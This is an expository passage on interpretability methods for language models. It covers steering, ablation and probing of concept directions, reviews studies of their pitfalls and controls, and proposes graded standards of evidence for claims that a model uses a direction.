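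Suppose later layers use only the first coordinate. Adding a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction raises that coordinate by 0.04, while adding one along the difference of means raises it by 0.71. Removing the probe's direction from every activation leaves 96 percent of the difference in the first coordinate, so the model would behave almost exactly as before.

### Steering step by step

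In steering, the researcher adds the direction to the activations and observes how the output changes. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested this in 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. For a concept such as Paris, their method has five steps:

1. Average the activations for a few sentences about Paris, subtract the average for neutral sentences, and scale the result to length 1. Call it $\hat{d}$.
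2. Choose the layer and the strength on some of the concepts, and keep the rest for the final measurement.
3. While the model reads a neutral prompt, replace the activation $h$ at that layer with $h + c\lVert h\rVert \hat{d}$, where $c$ is the strength. If the activation has length 80 and $c$ is 0.5, the added vector has length 40.
4. Measure how much the push raises the log probability of words linked to Paris, such as "France" and "Eiffel", relative to words linked to a matched control, Tokyo.
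5. Repeat with the Tokyo direction, which should have the opposite effect, and with random directions of the same length, which should have neither.

These steps follow four rules that Wu and colleagues propose for any such study. Researchers should choose settings on one set of data and measure results on another, use strengths that are comparable across models, include controls for specificity, and report every result with a confidence interval and a comparison to a null distribution.

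Wu and colleagues first broke these rules on purpose. They added each direction at its original length, at a fixed layer, and measured only the probability of the first target token. The effect of steering then grew steadily across five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but the trend was no longer significant when any one of the three choices was corrected. Without a correction, it could be mistaken for an ability that emerges with scale. The added vector was between 12 and 27 percent as long as the activation, depending on the model, so some models were steered much more strongly than others.

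| Qwen3 model | Concepts passing, fixed layer and strength | Concepts passing, settings chosen on other concepts | Average effect with chosen settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50% | 71% | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 88% | 100% | 17.2 |
| 4B | 25% | 79% | 6.9 |
| 8B | 50% | 79% | 13.2 |
| 14B | 25% | 75% | 13.1 |

A concept passes if its own direction, the control direction and the random directions all behave as expected. The two sets of pass rates aren't directly comparable because they come from different analyses, but the fixed settings clearly give erratic results. Every model did best at about 80 percent of its depth, but the fixed layer was at two thirds. As the push got stronger, the effect grew and then declined, because strong pushes degraded the output.

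The average effect was significantly above zero at every model size when settings were chosen on other concepts. Across the five Qwen3 models, the effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling in size, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.73. Wu and colleagues conclude that there is no detectable trend, but they say this doesn't prove that size is irrelevant.

Even that interval is probably too narrow for a claim about size. It comes from resampling the 24 concepts with the five models held fixed. But each model is a separate training run, and their averages differ by far more than the slope explains. An ordinary regression on the five averages in the table, which allows for those differences, gives an interval of roughly −3.7 to 4.3, so five models are too few to say much about the effect of size in either direction.

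Concrete concepts were easier to steer than abstract ones. In Qwen3-8B, the average effect was 20.4 for objects, 17.4 for people, 14.6 for cities, 8.2 for animals and 7.5 for abstract concepts such as freedom and justice. Concreteness can't fully explain these differences, since animals are concrete too. The scoring may also favour concepts that have distinctive words. "Eiffel" is associated with Paris rather than Tokyo, but many words associated with freedom are also associated with justice.

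Wu and colleagues also looked for single neurons that respond to one concept. In a representative model, the most selective neurons had a d-prime of about 6 on the data used to find them and about 2 on held-out data. If scores are normally distributed, AUROC falls from 1.00 to 0.92, which is still high. But several concepts did worse than pseudo-concepts that went through the same selection. Forcing one of these neurons to be active made the output worse without making the model write about the concept.

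### What successful steering leaves open

Pushing a model's activations along a direction can change the output even if the model never uses that direction on its own. In a late layer, a direction for Paris may only raise the probability of the word "Paris", much as editing the output probabilities would. Wu and colleagues used directions that came partly from sentences containing the name, and scored the effect with a list of related words. They suggest leaving out the name and measuring effects that don't depend on particular words.

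The push may also be far larger than any difference in real text. Suppose the averages for abstract and concrete sentences are 3 apart along a direction, and activations have length 80. A strength of 0.5 adds half that length, 40, which is more than 13 times the natural difference. When Wu and colleagues added the Paris direction to Llama-3.1-8B at a strength of 0.2, a short story moved to a Parisian street and remained fluent. At 0.35, the model only repeated "Parisian" and "Paris France". A result is more informative about normal processing if the shifted scores stay within the range for ordinary sentences.

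Random directions are an important control because some behaviour changes when a model is steered in almost any direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* steered three models towards "unknown", a direction for questions that the model can't answer correctly. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, the share that became "I don't know" rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Much of the effect is therefore specific to the "unknown" direction, but in one model random directions produced almost a third of it.

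The two studies define a fair comparison differently. Wu and colleagues keep the length of the added vector at a fixed fraction of the activation's length. The "unknown" experiment instead adjusts the strength until each direction changes the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that vectors of equal length can disturb the model by different amounts, so matching the effect on neutral sentences seems better for comparing directions. However, one direction could still disturb the task itself more than another does.

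### The best direction for detecting and the best for steering

The same experiments tested whether one direction can be best at both detecting and steering. The researchers constructed a continuous range of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within categories and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a probe that avoids directions with a lot of variation, as linear discriminant analysis does. A very large $\lambda$ gives the difference of means. They measured detection and steering along this range for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

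In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best when $\lambda$ was close to the average variance of one coordinate, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering was best when $\lambda$ was 10 to 316 times that variance, which gives a direction much closer to the difference of means. When the researchers repeated the measurements at ten depths, the pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations.

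Steering with the wrong direction weakened the effect more for some concepts than for others. For truthfulness, a direction close to the best probe had 21 to 64 percent of the effect of the difference of means. For sentiment it had 76 to 100 percent, but this range depended on the texts. The probe used the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. When both used the steering prompts, the range fell to 22 to 54 percent.

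A simple calculation explains most of the pattern. If only the part of the push along the difference of means affects the output, a direction's effect depends on its cosine with that difference. The probe directions had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 and could be pushed only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as the difference of means before reaching the same side effect. With a cosine of 0.3 and a push 1.4 times as hard, we would expect 0.3 × 1.4, or 42 percent, of the effect of the difference of means. This calculation predicted where steering would work best in all six cases, but it consistently underestimated the effect in Gemma.

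The two roles also differed when the researchers transferred directions from one model to another, using a linear map fitted on neutral text. Probes kept 81 to 91 percent of their above-chance AUROC, while the difference of means kept 44 to 93 percent of its steering effect. But AUROC near its ceiling overstates how well the probes transferred. Measured by d-prime, they kept 65 to 79 percent.

These results agree with Marks and Tegmark, who found a much weaker effect for logistic regression than for the difference of means. The results also mean that if steering with a probe's direction has little effect, this is poor evidence that the model doesn't use the concept, because a nearby direction might steer it well. The new experiments are limited because the researchers fitted and tested the truthfulness directions on a single dataset and measured changes in the margin between answers, which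 need not change the model's answer.

### Ablation step by step

Ablation tests whether a model relies on a direction by removing it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT. They trained a linear classifier to read a property such as part of speech, removed the direction it used, and repeated this with new classifiers until no linear classifier could read the property. Then they measured how much worse BERT had become at predicting words, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. How well a classifier could read a property was a poor predictor of how much removing that property hurt BERT's word predictions.

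For a single concept direction $u$ of length 1, the test has five steps:

1. Fit $u$ on one set of texts.
2. Run the model on other texts, replacing each activation $h$ with $h - (h \cdot u)u$ at one layer or at all of them.
3. Train a new probe on the altered activations to check whether the concept is still readable.
4. Measure a behaviour that should depend on the concept and one that shouldn't.
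5. Repeat with random directions and with directions for unrelated concepts.

For abstractness, the researcher could ask the model whether a person can touch the thing a sentence is about. If the model uses the direction $u$ to answer, removing $u$ should make those answers worse and leave answers to other questions, such as what tense the sentence is in, unchanged. The unrelated directions in step 5 should account for about as much of the variation in activations as $u$ does. Otherwise, removing $u$ might do more damage only because it changes the activations more.

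The way researchers choose what to switch off can change the conclusion. Wu and colleagues also switched off neurons associated with Chinese or English and measured how much worse the models became at each language. When they ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's errors, switching off the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but switching off the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. When they instead ranked neurons by how active they were in each language, which they did for nine of the models, the Chinese and English results were each significant in seven. A neuron can be very active on Chinese text without contributing much to the model's predictions.

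### When removal lowers separation by construction

Some ablation results follow from arithmetic alone. Henry measures separation as the distance between the two category averages, divided by the spread within categories, and uses the difference of means as the direction. Removing that direction at a layer makes the two averages there identical, so the separation falls to zero for any labels, including random ones. In the first toy example, the four texts had category averages of (6, 5) and (2, 2), and the direction, scaled to length 1, was (0.8, 0.6). After removal, both averages are (−0.24, 0.32).

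Henry removed directions in this way in 29 models with up to 14 billion parameters and measured separation at the final layer. Across 472 combinations of concept and model, separation fell by an average of 66.3 percent, compared with 0.07 percent for random directions. In every combination, removing the concept direction reduced separation more than removing any of the ten random directions.

Measuring at the final layer helps when the removal happens earlier, because the layers in between can restore the difference. But Henry's method always ends the last range at the final layer, so some removals may happen at or very near the point of measurement. If they all happened exactly there, the formulas would give a reduction of 100 percent, so the formulas alone can't explain the average of 66.3 percent. That average still depends partly on depth, since a later removal leaves fewer layers to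 restore the difference. It also leaves out 21 combinations in which removal didn't lower separation. Counting those as zero would reduce the average to 63.5 percent, and separation rose in some of them.

Random directions are a weak baseline here too, since by chance they should remove only about 0.02 to 0.2 percent in these models. The result does rule out the possibility that removing any direction would destroy the separation, which is all Henry claims for this control.

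A fairer control changed another of Henry's conclusions. The first version of the paper reported that removing directions at chosen layers worked much better than removing them at other layers of similar depth. But that comparison removed the direction at several layers in one case and at only one layer in the other. When both used the same number of layers, the chosen ones did better in only 53.3 percent of combinations, and Henry withdrew the claim.

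Testing on new texts avoids the arithmetic problem, although it can show that little has been removed. In Gemma 2 2B, a probe's AUROC on held-out pairs was 0.948 before removal and 0.95 after. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.995 to 0.64. Gemma's AUROC probably didn't fall because its directions are unstable. If directions from two halves of the data have a cosine of 0.76, each has a cosine of about 0.87 with the true difference between the categories, so removing one of them leaves about half the length of that difference in new texts.

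None of these measurements involve the model's output. Henry designed a test of behaviour but hadn't run it, and language models wrote all the passages. The results are therefore evidence that the direction accounts for much of the separation in those passages, but they don't establish that the models use it.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Steering tests whether a direction is sufficient to change a model's behaviour, and ablation tests whether it is necessary. Many studies show only that a direction detects a concept and steers the model. The argument for also requiring ablation is that a direction can do both without being the one the model relies on. For example, the difference of means may mix the direction the model uses with another property that correlates with the labels, such as formality. Steering far enough along this mixture still moves the model along the direction it uses,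 but ablating the mixture may mostly remove the other property.

In Gemma 2, the difference of means detected and steered refusal, yet removing it raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. After the axis with the most variation within categories was discarded and the direction refitted, removing the new direction lowered the rate by 17 points. But neither fitting method is always better. In Llama 3, removing the difference of means reduced sycophancy, while removing the logistic regression direction had no clear effect.

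A necessity check is worth requiring for any claim that a model uses a direction, but a direction that fails it may still be used. Suppose a model refuses a request when either of two directions has a high score. If both do, removing one doesn't stop the refusal, although the model uses both. Later layers can also rebuild what the researcher removed. Conversely, a direction can pass the check because removing it damages the model generally, so behaviour that shouldn't depend on the concept has to stay the same.

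Swapping is a gentler test than adding or removing. The researcher takes a sentence about limestone and a sentence about censorship and swaps only their scores along the direction. Both scores come from real sentences, so neither is extreme, though each may still be unusual for the sentence it is moved to. If the model then treats limestone as something that can't be touched, and its other answers about the sentence stay the same, that is good evidence that it reads the concept from this direction.

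### Graded verdicts

The verdicts below are ordered from weakest to strongest, but a direction can qualify for a later one without qualifying for all the earlier ones. For example, the difference-of-means direction for truthfulness works well for steering in some models where it detects truthfulness poorly.

| Verdict | Evidence it requires | Must the evidence come from natural text? |
|---|---|---|
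| Separates the categories in these prompts | Held-out words, and a score well above that for shuffled labels | No |
| Responds to the concept in these prompts | Suspected cues crossed with the concept, and better results than a text classifier and unrelated category pairs | No |
| Detects the concept in a stated kind of text | The original direction and threshold, applied unchanged to a random sample that people have labelled | Yes, from that kind of text |
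| Is stable across kinds of text | Directions refitted at the same layer on different words and sources, which agree once sampling noise is allowed for | Yes, from at least two sources |
| Can change the model's output | Steering on held-out prompts, with a matched side effect, that beats random and unrelated directions | No, but the verdict covers only the kind of prompt tested |
| Is used by the model | Removal or swapping that changes the predicted behaviour, leaves other behaviour alone, and beats equally large changes along unrelated directions | Yes, if the claim is about ordinary use |
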